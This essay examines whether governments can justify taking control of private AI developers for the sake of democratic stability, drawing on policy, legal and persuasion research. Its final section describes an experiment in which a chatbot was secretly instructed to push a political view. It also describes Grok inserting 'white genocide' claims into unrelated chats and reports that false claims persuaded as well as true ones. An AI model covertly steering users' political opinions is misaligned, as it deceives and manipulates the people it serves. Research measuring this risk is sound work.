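# Whether governments can justify taking control of privately built AI systems that affect democratic stability

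## What it means for a government to control an AI system

State control of an AI system means that a government, and not only the company that built the system, decides how people may build, release, use or pay for it. This does not require government ownership. States have held similar powers over banks, drug makers and nuclear plants for decades, but they have few settled powers over AI. Whether they should have more became a public question in early 2026, when the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic clashed over military use of Anthropic's models. One argument for control is that private firms now make choices that may affect elections, jobs and public order, and that in a democracy elected governments should have the final say over such choices. The debate depends heavily on what "AI system", "stability" and "control" mean, and people on every side use these words loosely.

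### Models, weights and compute

The systems in dispute are mostly general-purpose models, programs that write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. It feeds text and other data to a huge network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the network's errors until the network does useful things, rather than writing out the model's behaviour as rules. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing. Publishing the weights, as the makers of open-weight models do, is irreversible because no government order can recall the copies.

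Compute refers to the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Data centres are large and expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a state can find them far more easily than a model file.

Companies build nearly all frontier models. The American leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and China's developers are a mix of private and quasi-private firms. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. Unlike the atomic bomb, to which it is often compared, frontier AI did not come out of a government programme. Universities supplied many of the ideas, but technology companies had the capital, scarce engineers and paying customers that training at scale required. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI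 researcher who expects the government to take the lead, credits the companies in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, with taking AI from an academic project to the commercial stage "in a way only a startup can".

### Democratic stability

Democratic stability is a country's continued ability to hold fair elections, change governments peacefully, and keep public order and individual rights. Outsiders can check whether the vote took place on schedule, whether courts or observers could verify the count, and whether the losing side left office. They can also check whether the police and the courts kept working without emergency powers, and whether people could still speak, assemble and sue the government. An AI system threatens democratic stability if at least one of these conditions would be worse with the system than without it. Calling AI destabilising without identifying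 which condition would get worse makes no testable prediction.

Democratic stability differs from national security, which is the protection of a country against foreign attack, espionage and sabotage, and from economic stability, which concerns jobs, prices and banks. The concepts overlap, but a country can lose one and keep another. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the next election may still go as planned despite the grave security failure. Mass layoffs are an economic shock, and they also threaten democratic stability if, for example, unrest prevents a vote or a government uses the unrest as a reason to suspend rights. A dictatorship can be secure and prosperous without having any democratic stability. A government can also damage democratic stability in the name of security, for instance by deciding before an election what chatbots may tell voters.

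Aschenbrenner's chapter mixes different arguments for government involvement. Most of its case is about stolen model weights and military advantage over China, but it also raises the concern that individual chief executives could gain enough power to overthrow the US government. This risk bears directly on democratic stability, and it calls for a different remedy, because better security at a data centre does not restrain its owner.

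### The powers that make up control

The term "nationalization" is too broad to show what a government gains. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* replaces it with narrower questions about custody of a system, authority over its release, access to it, and who makes the final decision. Control can be divided slightly more finely into seven powers.

The power to inspect a company gives a government access to test results, incident reports and the location of large computing clusters. Without this access, it has little basis for using any of the other powers. The power to set conditions on training applies before a model exists. For example, officials might require a permit for training runs above a certain amount of compute. Holding the weights means physically possessing the file or the only machines that can read it. Release authority is the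 power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. The power to direct use applies after release and includes deciding whether the army gets service on terms the developer dislikes. A government can take profits through dividends, a special tax or a cap on investors' returns. The power to appoint managers includes choosing the chief executive, which gives a government indirect influence over everything else.

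A government can have some of these powers without the rest. For example, it may own a tenth of a company's shares and learn nothing about the next training run, or it may be able to stop a launch through a regulator without owning any shares.

| Form of control | Powers that move to the state | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Seeing inside | Every decision |
| Stop orders | Release authority, as a veto only | Training, weights, profits, managers |
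| Compelled supply | Directing use, for the government's own orders; sometimes conditions on training | Usually the weights; sales to others, profits, managers |
| Shareholding | A share of profits; with special rights, a veto or a board seat | Daily decisions on training, release and use |
| Seizure | All seven | Nothing; in the US, the former owners have a claim to just compensation |

The table simplifies the real cases. A stop order lets officials block a model but does not let them make the company build a better one. The control that a shareholding gives depends on the rights attached to it, and a golden share, a small or symbolic holding with a veto, can give more control than a large ordinary stake. A third party is often involved too, because developers train and run many of their models on rented machines. The Cairo Review suggests that the big cloud companies may become regulators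 of a sort, because they can see misuse and cut off access.

### Soft nationalization

Between the mildest and the harshest of these forms is what analysts call soft nationalization, in which a government gains increasing control over companies that stay privately owned. The tools available to it fall into four groups.

A government can intervene in an AI developer's management by posting permanent liaisons inside the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It can also insist on choosing directors and executives, as the US government did at the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It can limit operations by capping compute or by requiring approval for large training runs, identity checks on customers, or licences for particular uses. Security rules range from clearances and travel limits for researchers to classified research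 and a switch that lets a federal agency shut a model down. Financial measures vary most, from a windfall tax or a minority stake to a majority holding, as in General Motors in 2009, or an outright purchase.

A single, dramatic government takeover seems unlikely in the United States. American companies lead the field, and the US government wants to keep that lead. Full nationalization would remove the competition that helped to produce it. It would also bring years of litigation, and in Google's case it would mean separating a research laboratory from one of the largest corporations in the world. If officials mainly want to keep the model weights from China, a security rule may be enough, without the government having to buy the company.

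A reasonable objection is that this reasoning treats AI as an ordinary industry. Litigation costs would hardly deter a government that believed superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, was about to arrive. Defenders of the soft model answer that even a frightened government would want only certain kinds of control and would gain little from owning the rest of the business. That is plausible, but it leaves little difference between the soft model and nationalization. A state that holds a model's weights and decides on its release already has most of what people fear or hope for from nationalization, and mainly lacks the profits.

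The bigger problem with the term "soft nationalization" is its breadth. It covers both a rule on incident reports and the government's choice of a chief executive. Saying that soft nationalization has begun means little without saying which powers have moved to the government.

### A staged path, and what might speed it up

The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence of government controls in the United States. The first stage is visibility, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains access to training runs, restricts the release of weights, limits some models to vetted users and has a say over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The third is operational integration, in which developers run classified projects in secure facilities, depend on defence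 contracts, and get chips and electricity according to government priorities. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. The essay compares this to the defence industry, where firms stay private, the public depends on them, and the state gets priority in an emergency.

The US government had exercised some control over AI developers by the middle of 2026. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. President Trump's order of June 2026 created a voluntary channel for developers to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejected any licensing scheme. The Cairo Review describes the result as state access without formal state control, though it also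 cites reports that executives now feel the government expects early access even though the order makes it voluntary.

These stages are more useful for ranking the severity of government control than for predicting the order in which it happens. Governments can reverse a step, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. They can also move to a later stage before finishing an earlier one. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its model Fable 5, which is a form of conditional permission, while visibility still depended largely on goodwill.

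The essay names four triggers that could push Washington towards integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe. Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected organisations was an early version.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
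- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override the developer.
- A geopolitical shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

All of these concern national security, and none involves a disputed election, a government that will not leave office, or lost rights. If the account is right, the United States could go as far as seizure without anyone having shown that AI had harmed its democracy. The argument from democratic stability would then have to justify powers that the state had acquired for other reasons.

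### The forecast of a government project

The best-known prediction of state control is in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He predicted that some form of government project to build human-level AI and then superintelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He called this a description of what would happen whether or not anyone liked it. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI that could hack critical systems on its own. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

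His reasons were that no private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies, that only the state had a tested chain of command for something so powerful, and that commercial rivals would not slow down for safety. He did not insist on formal ownership and would accept a joint venture or a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon backed the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that the commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level). Cost was not an obvious barrier, since *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the yearly cost below the Apollo programme's as a share of the US economy. Epoch AI also calculated that pooling the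 country's compute in one organisation would, on its own, bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year.

As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner appears to have correctly predicted what would alarm Washington but not, so far, how it would respond. Mythos's skill at finding software flaws was the frightening demonstration he expected, and intelligence agencies are involved. A federal task force under the director of national intelligence has 120 days to report on AI risks and government oversight, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). It is called the "Super Intelligence Force", but "Super Intelligence" here covers every kind of AI. Trump ordered that the term replace "Artificial Intelligence" in official use, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

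But the laboratories have not merged, and nobody has appropriated trillions. The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories, according to the government's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. It aims to speed up science with AI, not to build the successor to the companies' models. Stan reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) that federal agencies had committed a little over $5 billion to it by July 2026. Contrary to the forecast, companies are also contributing resources to the government. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others providing tools and computing time.

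The administration's stated policy also points away from a takeover. When it announced an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Under the follow-up plan, six companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In the table's terms, very little has permanently shifted to the government beyond a partial and mostly voluntary power to see inside.

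*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an early reply to Aschenbrenner, may explain part of the gap. It disputes the analogy between AI and the bomb. If advanced AI is an input to thousands of different products, more like electricity than a warhead, a government can keep its military secrets without controlling the industry that supplies the input, as governments already do with most military technology.

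The forecast's window runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it a failure. Failure would also be hard to identify. A merged laboratory at a guarded site would clearly count as the project, but if a Lockheed-style contract counts too, a few more years of ordinary defence procurement could appear to fulfil the forecast while the companies still decide which systems to train and when to release them.

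## The argument for state control, premise by premise

A forecast that governments will take control of AI does not show that they would be right to do so. People who think they would be right usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Some privately built AI systems materially affect democratic stability.
2. Decisions with such effects should answer to the public.
3. The developers who make these decisions do not answer to the public, and their incentives differ from the public's.
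4. Milder measures will not solve the problem.
5. State control would do better.

If these premises all hold for the same system and the same decision, governments may take control of that system. Suppose one company's chatbot sways voters, another company's model is good at finding software flaws, and a third company hides its test results. Each fact may support one of the premises, but together they give no reason to take over any of the companies.

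### What each premise requires

The first premise is true of a system only if the system makes some condition of democratic stability worse, and "materially" means that the harm must exceed some threshold. A chatbot that changes one vote in a hundred thousand will almost never change who governs. The effect also depends on what people would use instead. If a model is withdrawn and its users move to a rival that gives the same answers, the model was making little difference.

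The premise that such decisions should be accountable to the public is a claim about values, so no experiment can settle it. On a weak reading, developers must give reasons for what they do, and courts or legislators can reverse their decisions afterwards. Most people would accept that, but it justifies only oversight. On a strong reading, elected officials make the decisions themselves. This would justify state control, but it needs much more defence, since many private decisions affect public life and few people want ministers to make them all.

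The premise about developers combines a claim about accountability with a claim about motives. Developers already answer to courts, customers and shareholders, so the claim about accountability is true only if these don't constrain important decisions. On motives, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that both companies began as attempts to keep AI out of unrestrained corporate hands and then gave way to the same market incentives as everyone else. Yet in early 2026 Anthropic risked its work for the Department of War by refusing to allow "any lawful use" of its models, because it would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Greed does not easily explain the refusal, but voters had no say in it.

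Robert Wiblin, replying to Anthropic's critics, argues that people may weigh a democratic process against the outcome it would produce. That seems right, so a private decision's lack of accountability is a reason against it, but not a decisive one.

To show that milder measures will not suffice, an advocate has to compare state control with the best available alternative, not just with the status quo. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a series of increasingly strict alternatives. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start. Security standards would also tighten gradually, and auditors would receive usage reports from data centres. At the strictest stage, a regulator would decide, based on independent tests, whether a company may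 release a model. The strictest measures are already state control in the sense used here, because they give officials authority over release. Which measures count as milder therefore depends on the form of control being defended, and the premise needs a separate defence for each form. For example, an advocate of seizure has to show that release approval would fail.

The last premise compares a real government with a real company. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects it from the left, arguing that if AI is a tool for cheapening labour, public ownership would not change that. The phrase "do better" could also mean either better at protecting democratic stability or better once every downside is counted, and a government could do better in the first sense but not the second.

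The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues bluntly for seizing AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published by the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. By his account, a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress would have regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also complains that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories to tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that this was "a sovereignty question" and that the owners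 should get nothing.

His complaint about secrecy is good evidence that developers do not answer to the public. The rest of the argument has less support. A weak bill from one company does not show that a strong law would fail, and a power to inspect would address the secrecy without any transfer of ownership. His suspicions that the companies are frauds and that they have a weapon also call for different responses, because if they are frauds there is no weapon to seize. Ackerman had addressed this a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, by saying that opponents can use the industry's claims about national security against it without believing them. That may work as political strategy, but people cannot justify taking someone's property with a claim they doubt. The essay also calls the state the only power "commensurate" with the industry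 and proposes using the Defense Production Act. Ackerman wants a resurgent left to use the powers in that law, but Congress gave them to whoever is president.

### Why such decisions should answer to the public

The philosopher Philip Pettit has the most developed account of what is wrong with unaccountable power. He holds that a person is unfree when somebody else could interfere in their choices at will, even if nobody does, and he calls this condition domination. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (2021), which Chrysostomos Mantzavinos wrote and Pettit approved, illustrates this with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, lets his wife Nora do nearly everything she likes, but the law of the time would let him stop her whenever he chose. She depends on his goodwill, so Pettit does not count her as free.

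"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled rather than random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes two accounts of control. On the procedural account, effective rules that everyone knows must constrain the power. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or through others.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to advertising and social media algorithms, which let technology executives influence elections while neither users nor national regulators can easily hold them to account. A chatbot fits the definition at least as well if its owner can rewrite its political answers overnight. Competition offers limited protection, because a dissatisfied customer who switches to another chatbot is still affected by an election in which other voters use the first one.

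This argument concerns what an owner could do, so it does not require proof that a model has already changed an election. But it supports nationalization less than advocates might hope. Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties (*dominium*) and by the state (*imperium*), as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and Pettit's followers fear both. Moving an uncontrolled power from a chief executive to a minister changes only who dominates. A government does not need to own a company to use the remedies that Hamilton takes from Pettit, which are to protect the weaker party, regulate the stronger one, and give the weaker party resources of its own.

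The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman turned a similar worry into a test for regulators. *The New Utilities* (Rahman 2018) argues that some firms control "infrastructural" goods on which much of social and economic life depends. By his definition, quoted in Frank Pasquale's review in the legal journal Jotwell, such a good has economies of scale that favour a few large suppliers, makes many other activities possible, and leaves people who lose access to it open to exploitation. AI models plausibly meet the second condition, and the cost of training pushes them towards the first. Whether users are vulnerable depends on how easily they can switch.

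Rahman would use firewalls to separate an essential service from a firm's other business, impose public obligations such as equal treatment of customers, and have the state provide a cheaper basic version of the service, known as a public option. In a later essay, *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018), he adds that regulators must themselves become more democratically accountable. His framework would justify inspection, conditions on service and a publicly run competitor, but it gives no particular support to seizure.

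The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted a much harsher argument. *Anthropic and Alignment*, by Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, first argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should not decide how the military uses the company's tools, because voters elect Congress and the president and nobody elected him. Thompson then makes a point he calls more "basic and brutal". Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson writes, Amodei is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate one. In that case, Thompson argues, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

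Noah Smith, an economics blogger, agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* and bases his case on the state's monopoly on the use of force. Americans may own a gun, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. He argues that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or carry out the people's will.

Thompson's brutal version is mainly a prediction that a state will not tolerate a rival. This applies equally to a dictatorship, so it does not show whether a takeover would be right. Smith gives the better reason, which is that laws and elections mean little if someone with a private arsenal can override them. That would justify even state custody of the weights for a model that could defeat the armed forces. It would not justify any state control of less capable models, and Thompson conceded in March 2026 that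 existing models obviously did not rival the US military.

The dispute was also a poor example of the problem. Anthropic was declining to sell certain services, which is different from possessing force of its own. Smith quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who agrees that private firms probably should not set policy limits for the military but thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract. OpenAI agreed that same week to supply the Department of War's classified systems, so the department had a replacement. Ball objected to the further threat against Anthropic's other business, which implied that every American company held its property only as long as the government had no use for it.

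Harm to outsiders is a more familiar reason for regulation. People who never use a model have not agreed to the risk that somebody will attack them with it, or that it will destroy their trade. States already respond to such harms with liability, taxes, licences and bans, depending on how bad the harm is and whether money can repair it. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that executives who predict devastation for workers can hardly call part-nationalization unfair. This may answer the executives' objection, but it does not show that public ownership is the right remedy. A tax could compensate the workers, and a government shareholding would not by itself save any jobs.

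The claim that the public helped to build AI is about money. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI producers because they built their products from the "collective knowledge of humanity". Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that the public should own what it made. If the companies do owe something to the people whose writing trained their models, they could pay it through a levy or a dividend. That debt would not by itself entitle those people to decide when a model is ready for release. The same reasoning would also apply to novelists and drug companies, who draw on common knowledge too.

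### Newspapers, banks and social networks

Adam Thierer complains in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same call for central management or public ownership. His complaint points to a serious objection, which is that the argument above also applies to newspapers. They affect elections, and voters cannot dismiss their owners, whose interests differ from those of readers. If that were enough to justify state control, a government could take over the press and so destroy one of the conditions of democratic stability.

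The full argument does not justify state control of newspapers. State control would do worse than private control, because a government that edits the papers before an election is more dangerous than a biased owner. The objection therefore defeats only versions of the argument that stop after the third premise.

Democracies do control banks. Supervisors inspect their books and tell them how much capital to hold, and in 2008 several governments took over large ones. Banks therefore give advocates of state control a precedent, but mostly for close supervision, with ownership as a temporary measure in a crisis. Social networks fall between the press and the banks. In *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, Rahman identifies three powers in such platforms, which he calls transmission, gatekeeping and scoring power, and considers how utility regulation could be adapted to them.

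An advocate who wants more control over AI than over newspapers still has to explain what makes AI different. Scale is one possible difference, though social networks also have enormous reach. Another is concentration. Belfield argued in 2024 that governance could focus on five to ten companies, and that many steps in the chip supply chain had only one to three firms, while nuclear export rules covered goods with between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But concentration also makes milder measures easier, since a government with only ten firms to monitor has less need to own them.

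The speed of innovation is a better reason for state control, but only for some kinds. Hamilton argues that technology companies innovate faster than state institutions can respond. This supports standing powers that officials can use within days, such as an emergency stop order. Bank supervisors have comparable powers because a bank run can be over in a weekend. Hamilton's argument gives little support to state ownership. Officials who cannot write rules quickly enough would not become quicker by running a laboratory, though they could slow its work down.

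The claim that AI has no substitutes looks weak. Schneier and Sanders, who favour public ownership if the companies fail, describe the best models as basically commodities, with Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind. Most customers can therefore switch. A model with a unique capability has no substitute, but perhaps only for a few months. Good substitutes also make control less useful, because anyone could still download similar systems after a government seized one company.

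The remaining reply is that AI systems can be dangerous in ways a newspaper cannot. Smith imagines an angry teenager who strips the safeguards from an AI agent and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Smith admits that danger alone does not decide the matter, since people can kill with cars and the economy depends on letting them drive. Still, this is the only reply that identifies particular capabilities and justifies strict control over them.

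However, designing viruses and breaking into computers, which set AI apart from newspapers, threaten democratic stability only indirectly, through the disorder an attack might cause. AI can threaten it directly by persuading voters, but newspapers do that too, so the distinction gives less support to an argument about democracy. An advocate of state control could answer that a newspaper's bias is public, whereas a chatbot can tell each voter something different in private. That difference is real, but it is a reason to let outsiders inspect the model, which is the mildest power on the list.

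### How courts would review a particular measure

Judges do not usually ask whether a government may control an industry in general. They review one measure against the rights of the people it affects. European courts do this with a proportionality test, which grew out of German administrative law. It now applies throughout EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights uses a looser version. The government must first identify a law that authorizes the measure clearly enough for people to foresee it. The court then considers four questions:

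1. Is the aim legitimate? Protecting fair elections is. Protecting the governing party is not.
2. Does the measure serve the aim? It must contribute something, but it need not solve the whole problem.
3. Would a milder measure do? The government loses if another measure would work equally well and intrude less on rights. It does not have to accept a gentler measure that works less well.
4. Is the gain worth the cost? Even a necessary measure fails if it does more harm to rights than it does good.

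The first two premises concern the aim and the size of the gain. The claim that the state would do better covers the second question, and the premise about milder measures covers the third. None of the five premises deals separately with costs, so an advocate who reads "do better" as "protect stability better" could defend all five and still lose on costs at the last step.

Courts apply the test with varying strictness. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude over economic policy and little over political speech. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), it accepted Britain's compensation terms for nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies and held that compensation need not always equal full market value. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight,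 partly because of broadcasting's power to influence people. A government worried about persuasive chatbots could cite that case, although the ban did not give the state control of any broadcaster.

American courts have no single equivalent. They sort a measure by the right it burdens, and the choice of category often decides the case.

| Question | US review of a limit on speech because of its content | US review of a taking of property |
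|---|---|---|
| Is the aim legitimate? | It must be compelling | It must be a public use, which courts read broadly |
| Does the measure serve it? | The government must show that it does | Courts rarely look closely |
| Would a milder measure do? | The government must use the least restrictive means | Courts do not ask |
| Is the gain worth the cost? | Not a separate step | Courts do not ask, but the government must pay just compensation |

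Rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face an easier standard. They must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this standard in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) to uphold a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the US market. The Court relied on the government's concern about data collection, not on anything TikTok's users said.

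Suppose three months before a national election, researchers find that a popular chatbot moves undecided voters several points towards one party. The government orders the developer to hand over the model's weights.

A European court would accept the order's aim if the government really was protecting the vote and would have acted the same way had the chatbot favoured its own side. But giving officials a copy of the weights would not stop the chatbot from influencing voters, because the developer could keep running its own copy. The order serves the aim only if the government also bans the developer from using the model, or wants the weights for an investigation. Investigators could instead test the model on the company's own machines and read the instructions it runs under. To stop the influence, the government could order the company to correct the model or suspend its answers about candidates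 until polling day. A court would probably find the transfer unnecessary unless the developer had already evaded such orders. The order looks even harder to justify when its harms are weighed against its benefits, because it would give a government about to face an election a tool known to sway voters. If the developer had defied earlier orders, a court might accept temporary custody by an independent body, with a duty to delete the file afterwards.

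An American court would first have to decide whether the chatbot's answers count as protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not settled. If they do, the order would have to meet the strictest standard because it targets the answers for what they tell voters. It would probably fail because the same milder measures are available. The aim would also be harder to defend than in Europe, because in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court called restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

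The developer's property claim would rest on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under that clause, so secret weights would probably count too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes Sanders's plan for half the companies' stock as unconstitutional under the clause, and the same objection would apply to Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing. But if Congress authorized the taking and the government paid for the weights, the clause would not require the government to show that it needed them. If the speech claim failed, an American court could therefore approve a transfer that a European court would reject as unnecessary.

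## Evidence that AI affects democratic and economic stability

The argument for state control begins with the premise that some private AI systems materially affect democratic stability. Researchers know most about persuasion, because they can randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one and compare their opinions afterwards. For jobs and hacking, they rely mainly on payroll records, benchmark scores and companies' own accounts of accidents. Those sources can show economic harm or a security failure, but they can't by themselves show that the harm or failure made an election unfair or caused public order to break down.

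### How persuasive AI is in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-argue people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

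The researchers tried to help the humans perform well. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. They also paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

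| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

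The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results are limited as evidence about elections. The points measure movement on an attitude scale, so a 10-point effect does not mean that a tenth of voters would switch sides. The effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later. And the researchers paid people to have political conversations, typically 14 minutes long, that few would otherwise seek out.

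### What happens when nobody has to listen

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve by giving its chatbot a hidden agenda. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it, and the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

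For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified version. At the end, people in one of these other groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

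Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on support for that proposal could be zero.

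This is consistent with the Oxford-led result, because the open conversation reproduced the usual large effect with the same issue and pool of voters. The difference is in how much persuasion people encounter when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already separated persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message.

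In the field experiment, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity explains only part of the gap between the effect in the field experiment and the effect of the open conversation. When Velez and his co-authors adjusted for people who never received the message, the field effect doubled to 0.068, still about a fifth of the open conversation's.

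The hidden message was also short, with sentences mentioning basic income totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. If AI persuades by making many claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a passing remark in a conversation about household budgets should have little effect. A company can make the chatbot argue harder, but then people notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users found even the restrained chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

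A company that set out to sway its users might have a larger effect, because it could train a model to be more persuasive, whereas Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. On the other hand, they picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Suppose the 1-point estimate did carry over to candidates, and a chatbot used by a quarter of voters moved one in a hundred of those users from one candidate to the other. The winning margin would change by half a percentage point. That could decide a very close race, but the company would still be far from able to choose governments.

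### Real elections

Some researchers have tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns. According to a summary by the think tank AEI, a study in *Nature* found that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger when the researchers repeated the experiment during Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election in 2025. For comparison, the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports experiments with 19,145 people, also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

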